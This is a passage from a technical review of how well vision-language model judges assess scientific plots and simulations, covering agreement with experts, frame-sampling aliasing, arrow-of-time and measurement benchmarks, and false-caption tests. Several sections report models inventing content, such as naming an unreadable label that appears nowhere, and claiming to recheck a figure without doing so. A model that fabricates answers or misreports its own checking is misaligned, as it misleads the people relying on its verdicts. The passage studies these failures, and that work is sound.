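The judge's ranking and the human ranking differ only in the order of LingBot-World and Project Genie, and their Spearman correlation is 0.90. But the judge scored the two weakest systems far too high. With a pass mark of 0.7, all five systems would pass on the judge's average and only three on the human average. *WMEval* therefore uses the judge only to compare models. *From Charts to Code* (2025) also found that VLM scores for charts were more reliable for ranking than as absolute scores, and that they tended to overestimate quality.

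A correlation over a handful of systems is also a weak statistical test. A random ordering of five systems would have a correlation of at least 0.90 with the true order about 4% of the time (5 of the 120 possible orders).

### Judges can share an error

Developers sometimes check a judge by getting a verdict from a second model. The second verdict is more useful if the two models make different mistakes. If each is wrong on 10% of simulations and their errors are independent, both are wrong on only 1%. If they share a weakness, they could both be wrong on the same 10% and still agree on every simulation.

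Tang and colleagues publish enough data to estimate how often this happened with their charts. GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5-Plus gave the same answer to 89.8% of the questions, but they matched the benchmark's usual judge, Qwen3-VL-Flash, on only 77.3% and 77.8% respectively. The usual judge differed from the human answer on just 5.9%. If these comparisons cover the same questions, GPT-5.2 must have differed from the human answer on at least 22.7 − 5.9 = 16.8% of them, and Qwen3.5-Plus on at least 16.3%.

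Since every answer is yes or no, whenever the two models disagree, exactly one of them contradicts the human answer. They disagreed on 10.2% of the questions, so they contradicted the human answer together on at least

$$\frac{16.8 + 16.3 - 10.2}{2} \approx 11\%$$

of the questions. If errors at these rates were independent, the figure would be about 3%.

On some of these questions, the human annotators may have missed faults that both GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5-Plus noticed. Someone would have to look at the charts to find out. But anyone who saw only the 89.8% figure would have had no reason to suspect a problem with either model.

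This is also why agreement within each group in the study by Ai and colleagues is weak evidence of accuracy. Alpha was 0.817 among the model judges and 0.669 among the experts. The model figure covers five runs each of three models, so 30 of the 105 possible pairs compare a model with itself, whereas each expert scored the outputs only once. Even without the repeated runs, a higher alpha would show that the models were more consistent, not more accurate.

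Chen, Liu and colleagues replaced their judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 and found correlations above 0.91 between the judges' rankings. Their conclusions about which language models write the best demonstrations therefore depend little on the choice of judge, although all three judges could still miss the same scientific error.

### Raters who see only what the judge sees

Most of these studies gave people and model judges the same material. This is a fair test of how well a judge reads an image, but it cannot reveal faults that the image does not show.

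Suppose there are 100 animations of a ball in a box. The physics is right in 70, the sampled frames show a fault in 10, and in the other 20 the ball passes through a wall and back between two sampled frames. If an expert and a model judge both see only the sampled frames, they will pass the same 90 animations and reject the same 10. Their agreement is 100% and kappa is 1, but both have accepted 20 of the 30 wrong animations, a false acceptance rate of 67%.

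Tang and colleagues' annotators were in a similar position, since they saw each chart and the questions but not the source documents. If a chart plots the wrong numbers but has the requested layout, clear labels and a visible trend, both the judge and the annotators would mark those items as correct.

Tang and colleagues also checked the numbers separately. When Gemini 3 Pro drew charts from market reports, the charts met 74% of the visual criteria on average, but the F1 score was only 0.20 for values it extracted from the reports and 0.45 for values it calculated from them. (F1 combines the share of required values that the model found with the share of its values that were correct, and 1 is perfect.) The visual and F1 scores are on different scales, but many charts that looked acceptable clearly had wrong data.

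*InteractScience* shows a similar gap between appearance and function. Chen, Liu and colleagues compared the judge's screenshot scores with automatic tests of whether each page's controls worked, on 143 problems. For the stronger models, a high score was almost no evidence that the controls worked, with a Spearman correlation of 0.06 for pages written by Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.16 for GPT-5. The correlation was highest, at 0.31, for the much weaker Qwen3-8B, perhaps because some of its pages failed at everything.

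The astronomers were partly protected from this problem because they could open the original notebook behind each task, which the judge did not receive. The notebook gave them more context for deciding whether a plot was scientifically useful. An equivalent safeguard for simulations would give experts the full animation, the code and the simulation data, while the judge gets only its usual frames.

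### Criteria that still lack an expert test

The evidence that VLMs can judge as well as experts is strongest for still images with explicit criteria. A VLM is about as good as an individual astronomer at deciding whether a plot conveys the same information as a correct one. It is nearly as good as a visualization expert at checking a rendering against a reference and a rubric. It nearly always gives the same answers as human annotators to simple questions about trends, order and grouping in a chart. VLMs have not reached this level in judging overall quality or design.

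None of the four main comparisons tested whether a judge can tell whether an animation conserves momentum, sends a wave in the right direction or spreads heat at the right rate. Chen, Liu and colleagues included physics demonstrations, but their judge scored single screenshots. The comparison by Jiang and colleagues involved simulated motion, but they used the data checks rather than the judge to test conservation laws.

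Experts can probably supply reliable labels for such a test. In *Sci-VBench* (2026), pairs of experts who rated AI-generated videos of scientific processes reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.842, far above the 0.53 among the astronomers. For conservation, the labels could come from the simulation data, without human raters.

The test would also need enough wrong animations for each criterion. If a judge accepted 10 of 100 animations in which a wave travels the wrong way, the 95% confidence interval for its false acceptance rate would run from about 5% to 18%. If it accepted 2 of 20, the interval would run from about 1% to 32%, which is too wide to decide whether the judge is safe to use.

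## Which physical criteria frames can show

Experts have not yet tested VLM judges on direction, diffusion and conservation. Until they do, a short calculation can show whether the sampled frames contain enough information to judge these criteria, and experiments with other videos suggest how well a model would use that information.

### When a wave seems to run backwards

Suppose the crests of a wave pass a fixed point $f$ times per second, and the judge receives one frame every $\Delta t$ seconds. The wave then advances by $f\,\Delta t$ cycles between frames. A periodic wave looks the same after any whole number of cycles, so an advance of 0.9 cycles gives exactly the same frame as a retreat of 0.1. Viewers normally assume the smaller movement, which is why wagon wheels in films sometimes seem to turn backwards. The apparent frequency is

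$$f_{\text{app}} = f - \frac{n}{\Delta t},$$

where $n$ is the whole number nearest to $f\,\Delta t$, and a negative result means that the wave seems to travel the wrong way. The viewer can rely on the direction only if the wave advances less than half a cycle between frames:

$$f < \frac{1}{2\,\Delta t}.$$

Eight evenly spaced frames from a ten-second animation, including the first and the last, have seven gaps of about 1.43 seconds. The Nyquist limit is therefore 0.35 Hz.

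| True frequency | Advance between frames | Apparent motion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 Hz | 0.29 cycles | Forward at 0.2 Hz |
| 0.35 Hz | 0.50 cycles | Direction impossible to tell |
| 0.6 Hz | 0.86 cycles | Backward at 0.1 Hz |
| 0.7 Hz | 1.00 cycle | None |
| 0.8 Hz | 1.14 cycles | Forward at 0.1 Hz |

If frames are sampled so slowly that a 0.6 Hz wave appears to move backwards, even a judge that interprets each frame accurately would fail a correct wave and pass one that travels the wrong way. Shende and Camburn's judge receives eight frames of each animation, and their system scales the motion to between 0.1 and 5 Hz. Those eight frames would have to span less than 0.7 seconds to keep a 5 Hz wave below half the sampling rate.

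Using more frames would solve this. An animation that lasts $T$ seconds needs more than $2fT + 1$ evenly spaced frames, so the 0.6 Hz wave needs at least 14. Uneven spacing would take fewer frames. One extra frame taken 0.1 seconds after the first would show the wave advancing by 0.06 cycles, which leaves little doubt about its direction. The judge would need the time of each frame, though, or it would get the speed wrong.

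The problem mostly doesn't affect a single pulse, because it has no identical neighbours. Its positions in two frames show its direction however far it has moved. The exceptions involve the edges of the domain. A pulse that bounces off the right-hand wall between two frames may seem to have been travelling left all along. Many simulations also use periodic boundaries, where a pulse that leaves on the right re-enters on the left. The pulse then behaves like a periodic wave whose cycle is one lap of the domain, so the half-cycle limit applies again.

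### Whether models follow the motion

Even when there are enough frames, only their order shows which way a periodic wave is moving. The shuffled frames of a sine wave moving left could equally well have come from one moving right. *Seeing the Arrow of Time in Large Multimodal Models* (Xue, Luo and Grauman, 2025) found that a model can do well on many standard video benchmarks while making little use of frame order. Shuffling or reversing the frames often made little or no difference to the accuracy of LLaVA-OV-7B, a small open model. The paper attributes this partly to the model and partly to the questions, many of which do not depend on order. A good score on a general video benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model can judge direction.

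Matta, Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Which Way Does Time Flow?*, directly tested whether models can judge temporal order. Their benchmark, AoT-PsyPhyBENCH, contains 212 three-second clips of everyday events such as falls, explosions and hands cutting something. Each clip appears both forwards and backwards, giving 424 videos, and the task is to say which way each video is playing. People answered correctly 89.2% of the time, while the open-weight models scored between 49% and 52%, where guessing would give 50%. The best model was Gemini 2.5 Pro on its lowest reasoning setting, with 61.1%, followed by GPT-4.1 with 60.1%.

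For a judge, the important error is accepting a reversed clip as normal, since reversed clips show physically wrong motion. Matta and colleagues do not report this error rate, but one can estimate it from their accuracy and F1 scores.

| | Accuracy | Forward clips judged forward | Reversed clips judged forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89.2% | 98% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, low reasoning | 61.1% | 80% | 58% |
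| GPT-4.1 | 60.1% | 66% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 56.1% | 96% | 84% |
| GPT-4o | 52.6% | 90% | 84% |

GPT-5 recognized nearly all the normal clips but also accepted 84% of the reversed ones, so a test using only correct animations would make it look like an excellent judge.

GPT-4.1 scored 57.3% with two frames per second and 60.6% with all 30, so missing frames do not explain these results. More reasoning did not help either, as Gemini 2.5 Pro fell to 58.7% on its highest reasoning setting. The gap between people and models partly reflects how Matta and colleagues selected the clips. They kept those on which people agreed and left out back-and-forth motion, where people scored only 61.1%. But that selection should have made the test easier for models too.

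The models date from 2024 and 2025. A follow-up, *Tracing the Arrow of Time* (Han, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), reuses Matta and colleagues' figures for commercial models instead of testing newer ones, but it does show where a VLM can lose the information. A VLM has an image or video encoder, and a projector that condenses the encoder's output for the language model. Han and colleagues trained a small classifier on the encoder's output alone. The classifier reached 88.8%, close to human accuracy, with V-JEPA-H, an encoder built for video, but stayed near 50% with encoders that mainly treat frames as separate images.

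One version of the InternVideo2 encoder supported 81.1% accuracy by itself, but a complete VLM from the same family scored 50.0%, even after training on the task. When Han and colleagues connected that encoder through a simpler projector that kept the frames separate, accuracy rose to 95.1%. Their final system reached 98.1%, well above human accuracy, so the task is solvable and the earlier failures come from how developers build the models. However, Han and colleagues trained their system on reversed videos, and an off-the-shelf judge may have none of this ability. The same training improved scores on two broader tests of temporal understanding by at most 6.0 and 1.3 points.

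Judging playback direction also differs somewhat from judging wave direction. Broken glass that reassembles itself looks impossible, but a film of a simple travelling wave played backwards shows a wave travelling the other way, which also obeys the wave equation. The judge therefore can't rely on physical common sense and has to perceive the wave's motion and compare it with the request.

*Which Way Did It Move?* (2026) comes much closer to this task. It uses synthetic videos of one object moving left, right, up or down, and shuffles the answer options so that a model cannot learn to favour a letter. *ORDO* (Luan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that this work found the direction could be read from the models' internal activity but did not show up in their answers. *ArrowGEV* (2026) describes a related failure. When Qwen2.5-VL-7B was asked to locate an event such as "opening a door" in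 reversed footage, where the door closes, it still picked out a moment. If the same happens with simulations, naming the expected event in a criterion could lead a judge to report it even when it does not occur.

In November 2026, Luan and colleagues reported tests of three recent open models on questions about speed and frequency from the TOMATO benchmark. Qwen3.5-9B scored 15.7%, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 32.4% and Molmo2-8B scored 30.5%, compared with 24.4% for guessing. In one video, a toy car travels farther in each successive interval, but all three models described its speed as constant.

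They then trained the models on 4,000 synthetic clips, designed so that the answer depended as much as possible on the order of the frames. For example, each clip of an object speeding up is paired with one of the same motion in reverse, where the object slows down. TOMATO scores rose by 14 to 22 points, and average accuracy over four motion benchmarks rose by 4.9 to 7.6 points. When they shuffled the frames during training, that average changed by less than one point. This is encouraging for simulation developers, who can generate such clips in any quantity. However, the three models are small, so the results are weak evidence about the largest current models.

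### Spreading is not yet diffusion

Take a drop of dye in a long, thin tube. If its concentration starts as a Gaussian (bell-shaped) curve, it stays Gaussian as it diffuses:

$$u(x,t) = \frac{M}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\; e^{-x^2/2\sigma^2}, \qquad \sigma^2(t) = \sigma_0^2 + 2Dt.$$

The variance $\sigma^2$ of the dye curve grows by $2Dt$, where $\sigma$ is the curve's width and $D$ is the diffusivity. The peak is proportional to $M/\sigma$, where $M$ is the total amount of dye, so the peak halves when the width doubles. With a starting width of 1, a starting peak of 1.00 and $D = 0.5$, the width reaches 2 and the peak falls to 0.50 at $t = 3$.

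A common plotting choice hides half of this. Unless the programmer fixes the colour scale, plotting software often fits it to the largest and smallest values in each frame. The colours then represent the concentration divided by its current peak,

$$\frac{u(x,t)}{u(0,t)} = e^{-x^2/2\sigma^2},$$

and $M$ has dropped out. The centre has the same bright colour in every frame, and the drop seems to grow without fading, as if someone kept adding dye. A judge could reasonably reject this correct animation. It could also pass one that had lost half its dye, since the frames would look exactly the same. If there is a colour bar, the numbers beside it would change from frame to frame, but the judge would have to notice them. Line plots have the same problem when the vertical axis rescales.

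Even with a fixed scale, seeing the dye spread does not establish that it diffuses. The diffusion law says that the variance grows in proportion to time. If particles simply flew apart at constant speeds, the variance would grow with the square of time instead. The two processes can have the same width at the start and at $t = 3$:

| Time | Width under diffusion, $\sigma^2 = 1 + t$ | Width under free flight, $\sigma^2 = 1 + t^2/3$ |
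|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 1.58 | 1.32 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 6 | 2.65 | 3.61 |

A judge that compared only the frames at 0 and 3 could not tell them apart. It would need at least one more frame and a fairly accurate measurement of the width.

The numerical method can also spread a pulse, even in a program that is supposed to carry it along unchanged. With a speed of 1, a grid spacing of 0.1 and a time step of 0.05, the simplest "upwind" scheme adds a spurious diffusivity of 0.025. If the requested pulse was also meant to diffuse at 0.025, its variance would grow twice as fast as it should, but every frame would still look like ordinary diffusion.

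Errors in the rate are hard to see because the width depends on the square root of the variance. If $D$ is 20% too large in the dye example, the width at $t = 3$ is 2.14 instead of 2.00, a difference of 7%. The error is much easier to see in a graph of the variance against time, which should be a straight line with slope $2D$, because a 20% error in $D$ changes the slope by 20%.

AoT-PsyPhyBENCH has a diffusion category, but it covers material flying outwards and small explosions, not the spread of heat or dye. People's F1 scores in this category were 84.6 out of 100 for forward clips and 78.7 for reversed ones. Matta and colleagues describe the scores of the three models they compared as moderate and below people's even for forward clips. The models did worse on falling objects and on people or vehicles moving forwards.

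These results matter less for simulated diffusion, where a smooth reversal, with dye gathering into a drop, is an unlikely fault. If a program has the wrong sign in front of $D$, the finest ripples grow fastest and the picture soon breaks up into noise, which a judge can see in a single frame. A wrong diffusion rate is a more likely error, and arrow-of-time tests do not cover it.

### A total needs the whole domain

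Conservation depends on the total over the whole simulation, so no single part of the picture can confirm it. Suppose the dye at $t = 3$ has the right width of 2 but a peak of 0.45 instead of 0.50. Since the peak is proportional to the total amount of dye $M$, 10% of the dye is missing. On a colour scale from 0 to 1 with 256 levels, the difference is about 13 levels at the centre and smaller everywhere else.

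The peak alone would not be enough either. The animation would also show a peak of 0.45 if no dye were missing but $D$ were about 31% too high, making the width 2.22 instead of 2.00. To tell lost dye from fast diffusion, the judge has to measure both the peak and the width.

Faint regions can be worse, because small errors there add up. The total amount of dye in this example is about 2.5 units. If the tube is 50 units long and a bug adds 0.005 to the concentration everywhere, the total rises by 0.25, or 10%, but the colour changes by only about one level out of 256, which is too little for anyone to see.

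Energy loss can be hard to see in frames. Kinetic energy is $\tfrac{1}{2}mv^2$, so a 10% loss lowers the speed by only about 5% ($\sqrt{0.9} \approx 0.95$). Some of the energy may also be invisible. When a uniform solid ball rolls without slipping, two sevenths of its kinetic energy is in its spin, and a plain ball looks the same whether it spins or not.

Frames show energy errors more clearly in some special cases. At the top of a bounce, a ball moving straight up and down has no kinetic energy, so its height gives its energy directly. A 10% energy loss makes the bounce 10% lower, which is easy to see if one of the frames falls near the top. Small errors can also accumulate until they are visible. Explicit Euler, the simplest method for advancing an oscillator, multiplies the energy by $1 + \omega^2\tau^2$ at every step, where $\omega$ is the angular frequency and $\tau$ the time step. With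 $\omega\tau = 0.01$, the gain per step is only 0.01%, but after 10,000 steps the energy is 2.7 times too large and the swing is about 65% too wide. A judge that sees the first and last swings has a good chance of catching this, but it is much less likely to catch a one-off error in a collision. In WorldSolver's billiard run, the judge gave nearly full marks to a video that failed the momentum check.

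### Measuring or guessing

*QuantiPhy* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) tests how accurately 21 models can measure quantities such as speed, using 3,355 questions about 569 short videos. Each question gives one real quantity, such as the length of a car, and asks for another, such as its speed. The known length converts pixels to metres, so a model that located the car precisely could calculate the answer.

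The score for an answer $\hat{y}$, when the true value is $y$, is the share of ten tolerances that it meets:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{\theta}\mathbf{1}\!\left(\frac{|\hat{y}-y|}{|y|} < 1-\theta\right), \qquad \theta \in \{0.1, 0.2, \ldots, 0.9, 0.95\}.$$

An answer off by 8% scores 0.9, and one off by 45% scores 0.5. The best model, GPT-5.1, averaged 53.1 out of 100, slightly better than if every answer had been off by 45%, although its errors varied a good deal. Human participants averaged 55.6. They estimated by eye, so agreement with people would be a poor standard for this task. A judge as accurate as they were would be far from detecting a 5% change in speed.

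Li and colleagues then ran two tests on 161 of the video questions to check whether the models were using the videos. In one, they removed the video. In the other, they multiplied the known quantity by a factor between 0.001 and 700, which multiplies the correct answer by the same factor.

| Model | Original question | Video removed | Known quantity altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.9 | 46.1 | 29.9 |
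| GPT-5.1 | 56.1 | 39.0 | 15.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 50.1 | 37.2 | 34.0 |
| GPT-5 | 34.2 | 50.8 | 29.6 |

The first three models kept between 70% and 76% of their score without video, and GPT-5 did better. Li and colleagues conclude that the models rely more on knowledge of typical sizes and speeds than on measurement. The video still helped three of these four models, which lost 13 to 17 points without it. The results with altered quantities are harder to interpret. It is somewhat reasonable for a model to discount a car length of 5,670 metres, but a simulation in unfamiliar units could cause the same confusion.

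The supplement to *QuantiPhy* includes a computer-generated basketball that accelerates at about 1.18 m/s², far less than under normal gravity. Asked for the acceleration, GPT-5.1 answered 9.8 m/s², the textbook value for a falling object on Earth. Asked for the speed at 1.5 seconds, it answered 14.7 m/s, which is 9.8 times 1.5. The true speed was about 1.03 m/s. A judge that recited the textbook value would pass a simulation that was supposed to reproduce Earth's gravity but got it wrong like this.

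The same model did much better in another case, where it used image-analysis tools to measure a car at 135 by 58 pixels and calculated a width of 2.44 metres, against a true width of 2.43. Its estimate of the car's speed was within 3%. Li and colleagues chose these cases by hand and report that answers to the same question varied considerably between attempts. Still, the cases suggest that a judge should measure with tools whenever it can. Most models did worse when Li and colleagues spelled out the steps in the prompt, asking for the pixel size, the scale and the final answer one at a time.

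### Finding faults on request

The videos in *ScenePhys* are closer to the animations that a judge would see. The 382 clips come from PhET, a collection of interactive teaching simulations, and many show gauges and sliders with readable values. Each clip comes with a conceptual question, a numerical question and a "trap" question that tests error detection. Scores on the trap questions were typically 0.5 to 1.3 points lower on a scale of 1 to 5.

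Finding errors thus seems to be harder than explaining what a simulation shows, even when the relevant numbers are on the screen. But the benchmark tested only three models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen-VL-Plus, all small or inexpensive and now well out of date. The clips also come from established teaching software, so the errors are presumably in the questions, not in the physics on screen. Finding such errors takes a somewhat different skill from spotting a faulty simulation.

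Capable judges can also disagree about motion. In *WORLDJEN*, Inbasekar, Rom and Shlomovits (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 score AI-generated videos on 16 qualities, including whether objects speed up and slow down naturally. One prompt asked for a galloping horse that comes to a sudden, sliding halt. The judges answered ten questions about inertia, such as whether the rider's hair keeps moving after the horse stops. These were their average scores, from 1 to 5, for the six video generators.

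| Video generator | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1 Fast | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| Kling v2.6 Pro | 4.2 | 2.8 |
| Wan v2.2 A14B | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| LTX-2 | 4.5 | 2.4 |
| Hunyuan v1.5 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Wan 2.1 1.3B | 4.5 | 2.3 |

For one prompt, Gemini ranked Veo last and Claude ranked it first. Inbasekar and colleagues call the two rankings perfectly inverted, with a correlation of −1.0, but the scores in the table give a Spearman correlation of about −0.2, which means the rankings are nearly unrelated. Inbasekar and colleagues chose this prompt as an example of failure, and the judges agreed better elsewhere. Across 20 prompts, the correlation between the judges' rankings of the six generators was 0.60 for inertia and 0.89 for general mechanics. With all 16 qualities combined, the two judges ranked the generators in the same order.

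Frame sampling may explain part of the disagreement. For questions about inertia, the judges received every fifth frame from roughly the first two seconds. Inbasekar and colleagues chose this window because they expected physical faults to be clearest at the start of an action. But by their description, the horse is at full gallop about 10% of the way through each video and settles after its halt at about 85%, which is more than four seconds into a five-second clip. The judges probably never saw the horse stop, and they saw the smallest share of Veo's clip, which lasted eight seconds. Sampling six frames per second is enough to follow a wave of up to 3 Hz, so the rate was adequate for judging direction, but the two-second window was poorly suited to an event near the end.

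### Making the criteria visible

Developers can draw much of the information a judge needs on the frames, and a reference scale is simple to add. In *QuantiPhy*, models scored higher on scenes with several moving objects than on scenes with one, perhaps because the additional objects helped them judge size and speed.

A 1% drift in a running total is almost invisible on an axis from zero to the full amount, while harmless rounding errors can look like a dramatic change on an axis fitted to the data. A better plot shows the percentage change since the start, after correcting for anything that entered or left, with lines marking the largest acceptable error.

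| Criterion | What must be visible | What to draw on the plot |
|---|---|---|
| A periodic wave travels left to right | Less than half a cycle of movement between frames | Time stamps, a marker that follows one crest, or a single image of position against time |
| A pulse travels left to right | Its position in two frames before it reaches a boundary | Time stamps and clearly marked boundaries |
| A substance spreads out | The growing width and the falling peak | One colour scale and one set of axes for the whole animation |
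| The spreading follows the diffusion law | The width at three or more known times | Time stamps and a graph of variance against time, with the expected line |
| The total amount stays constant | The whole domain, including faint regions and any flow through the edges | A running total, as a percentage change with error limits |
| Momentum or energy stays constant | The mass, velocity and spin of every object, and any outside forces | A running total with error limits, a scale bar, and marks on round objects to show their spin |

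## Whether the judge reads the plot

A running total with error limits helps only if the judge reads it. The judge can usually also draw on the request, the plot's title and its own knowledge of physics. The title is especially risky because the language model that wrote the program normally labels the plot too. If it titles a graph "Total energy (conserved)" and the curve drifts upwards by 10%, a judge that relies on the title will pass the plot.

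### Changing one thing at a time

To find out what a verdict depends on, researchers change one part of the input and keep the rest the same.

| Change to the input | What a judge that reads the plot should do |
|---|---|
| Replace the image with a blank one | Decline to answer, or do no better than chance |
| Swap in the image from another question | Report the mismatch, or do no better than chance |
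| Plant an error in the plot | Change its verdict from pass to fail |
| Add a false caption | Give the same verdict as without it |

The blank image is the easiest test to run, but a judge can pass it by using the picture only for a general impression. A planted error is more informative because it changes the detail on which the verdict should depend. The test also needs the unaltered plots, since a judge that rejects everything would catch every error. If the judge rejects a share $r$ of the correct plots and misses a share $m$ of the faulty ones, then

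$$D = (1 - m) - r$$

is the difference between its rejection rates for faulty and correct plots. A perfect judge has $D = 1$, and a judge whose verdicts have nothing to do with the error has $D = 0$.

The prompt must also allow either answer. *Towards Characterizing Scientific Image Utility and Upgradability* (2026) includes a prompt stating that the figure may or may not contain a deliberate error, and gives the model a way to report that it found none.

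VLMs often write, partway through an answer, that they will check the figure again. *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (2026) tested this by replacing the image at that moment with a similar one that had different content. The models failed to detect the swap, and accuracy fell by up to 60%. "Thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, were nearly three times as vulnerable as the ordinary versions. A judge's statement that it has rechecked the axis is therefore poor evidence that it did.

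### Errors planted in figures

*Blind Frames, Broken Stories* describes a system that turns scientific papers into short educational videos. A VLM has to check each figure before the system animates it, so the researchers tested DeepSeek-VL2, Qwen3.6-VL, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 on 70 scientific figures with controlled errors. The models rejected up to 86% of the correct figures and missed up to 86% of the planted errors.

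These are the worst rates across models and prompts, and they probably don't belong to the same judge. If they did, $D$ would be 0.14 − 0.86 = −0.72, and the judge would have rejected correct figures far more often than faulty ones. More likely, one judge rejected nearly everything and another accepted nearly everything. A judge that rejected 86% of figures at random would miss only 14% of the errors and still have $D = 0$, so neither rate is informative without the other.

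Asking the models to reason step by step did not solve the problem. The researchers list "knowledge contamination" and "spatial insensitivity" among the recurring failures. The first term suggests that a model's background knowledge interfered with its reading of the figure.

Spatial errors were also among the hardest to detect in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, a much larger test from April 2026. It gave four VLM judges more than 4,000 outputs with 40 kinds of planted errors, covering images and text about images. The judges often missed the errors, in some cases more than half the time.

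Adding figures can make a model reviewer worse at detecting errors. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), two models, Pixtral-Large and Qwen2.5-VL, reviewed papers that contained 145 verified errors. The odds of detecting an error were about 1.5 times as high with the text alone as with the text and figures. A prompt that told the models to verify the contents raised detection from 12.1% to 22.2%. The models are old, and the errors included invalid statistical claims and contradictory numbers, so this is only indirect evidence about reading plots.

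### False captions and unreadable labels

*How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (Oamen, Osei and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 250 bar charts, line plots and pie charts from research papers. GPT-4o scored each model's descriptions of the figures from 0 to 100 by comparing them with descriptions by trained annotators. GPT-5.2 averaged 91.6 with the figure captions and 89.6 without them, and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 90.2 and 89.3, so both got most of their information from the image.

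Oamen and colleagues changed how a subset of 100 figures was presented. Random noise made almost no difference, and low contrast lowered the two best models' scores by about five points. Tilting the figure by 15 degrees lowered scores by an average of 19.4 points across all eight models. Showing the whole page instead of the figure alone lowered GPT-5.2's score to 77.8. They describe the page effect as a drop of 2 to 5 points for most models, but in their published scores seven of the eight lost more than five. A judge may therefore read a plot less accurately from a screenshot of a whole results page than from an image cropped to the plot.

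They also wrote captions that were about 70% true but contained two or three false claims, such as a wrong value or trend. When GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3.1 Pro described one of these points, the description matched the image rather than the caption 89% of the time. Descriptions by Phi-4 Multimodal, a much weaker model, did so only 5% of the time.

Both models followed the image less often when the caption gave a false trend than when it gave a false number. Gemini followed it on 80% of the false trends and 95% of the false numbers, and GPT-5.2 on 84% and 94%. A judge of simulations most often has to assess trends, such as whether a total stays flat or a peak decays. GPT-5.2's overall description score under false captions was 91.3, almost the same as before, so the problem would not have shown up in a general quality score.

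A question can mislead a model, as a caption can. When Oamen and colleagues asked about chart elements that did not exist, Gemini scored 0.88 out of 1 for resisting the false premise and GPT-5.2 scored 0.77, even though the prompt included an instruction to say clearly when something was absent. A rubric written before the plot exists can easily contain a false premise, such as a question about the second peak of a curve that has only one.

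The two models differed most when a label was unreadable. Oamen and colleagues blurred one piece of text in each of 228 figures, choosing text that nobody could work out from the rest of the figure, and asked the models what the text was. Gemini acknowledged the problem 71% of the time. GPT-5.2 did so only 8% of the time and gave a specific answer 96% of the time; these figures overlap because a model could admit doubt and then guess. In one chart, where the hidden label was "Academic Funding", GPT-5.2 answered "Customer Support", a category that appeared nowhere in the figure. Across all the models, only 5% to 14% of specific answers were correct.

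The numbers on a colour bar can become just as unreadable when a system shrinks a plot before sending it to the judge. Shende and Camburn's judge can answer UNCERTAIN, but this protects the user only if the model uses that option. GPT-5.2 mentioned the unreadable text 23% of the time when describing the figure, and less often when answering a direct question about it. A judge could therefore transcribe the labels and mark any it cannot read before it sees the criteria.

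### Two fabrications found out of thirty

Oamen and colleagues also compared GPT-4o's scores, which covered all the descriptions, with human scores. Three annotators scored 120 descriptions that four models had written of 30 figures. On the 39 descriptions that two annotators scored, they agreed very closely (Krippendorff's alpha = 0.91). GPT-4o's scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.68 with the human scores and were 15 points lower on average.

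The gap depended on which model wrote the description, so subtracting 15 points from the human scale would not fix it. GPT-4o scored Gemma 3 27B 9.4 points lower than the annotators did and GPT-5.2 25.6 points lower, which made the difference between a weak and a strong model about 16 points smaller than in the human scores. Its ranking of the four models had a Spearman correlation of 0.80 with the human ranking, meaning one neighbouring pair was swapped. A random ranking of four models would do at least that well one time in six.

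The kinds of error they reported differed even more than the scores.

| Error | Descriptions flagged by annotators | Flagged by GPT-4o | Flagged by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong numerical value | 55 | 80 | 47 |
| Visual features left out | 11 | 110 | 11 |
| Purpose of the chart left out | 1 | 79 | 1 |
| Content that is not in the figure | 30 | 3 | 2 |

GPT-4o caught 47 of the 55 wrong numbers, but it also reported a wrong number in 33 of the 65 descriptions where the annotators had found none. It flagged omissions very often. It caught only two of the 30 descriptions with invented content, although it had the figure and a correct description to compare them with. Oamen and colleagues attribute these misses to the model accepting plausible fabrications as valid.

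Another judge, Mistral Large 3, did better than GPT-4o on the same descriptions, with a Pearson correlation of 0.80 and scores 9.8 points too low. GPT-4o is also an old model. Its weakness at spotting invented details does not necessarily undermine the blurring results, because in that test it only had to decide whether an answer admitted doubt and whether it named something specific. But the human check covered only the descriptions, so the accuracy of GPT-4o's decisions in the blurring test is unknown.

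*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) reports that VLM judges comparing two answers about an image tend to favour the more informative one, even when they could recognize from the image that it is wrong. A judge may show the same bias when a system gives it a long, confident explanation of a simulation along with the plot.

### A score labelled "conservation"

A judge can use the image but ignore the criterion it was asked to apply. *VisionQ* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 309 questions from computer vision papers. Each question shows two to four outputs of competing methods, such as depth maps or 3D meshes, and asks which is best on one criterion, such as the sharpness of edges. The correct answer is the output that the paper's authors claimed was best. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of 21 judges, agreed with the authors on 68.6% of questions, compared with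 32.2% for guessing. Always picking the image with the highest general quality score gave at most 41.7%.

Vu and colleagues then reran six of the judges with parts of the input changed. The table shows the share of questions each judge got right.

| Judge | Normal question | Criterion removed | Blank images | Images from another question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 63.8% | 31.1% | 30.4% |
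| GPT-5.3-codex | 61.2% | 52.4% | 30.4% | 26.9% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 58.6% | 55.3% | 27.8% | 27.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 56.0% | 51.8% | 26.9% | 30.7% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 53.7% | 52.1% | 30.1% | 31.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 45.6% | 39.5% | 29.8% | 33.0% |

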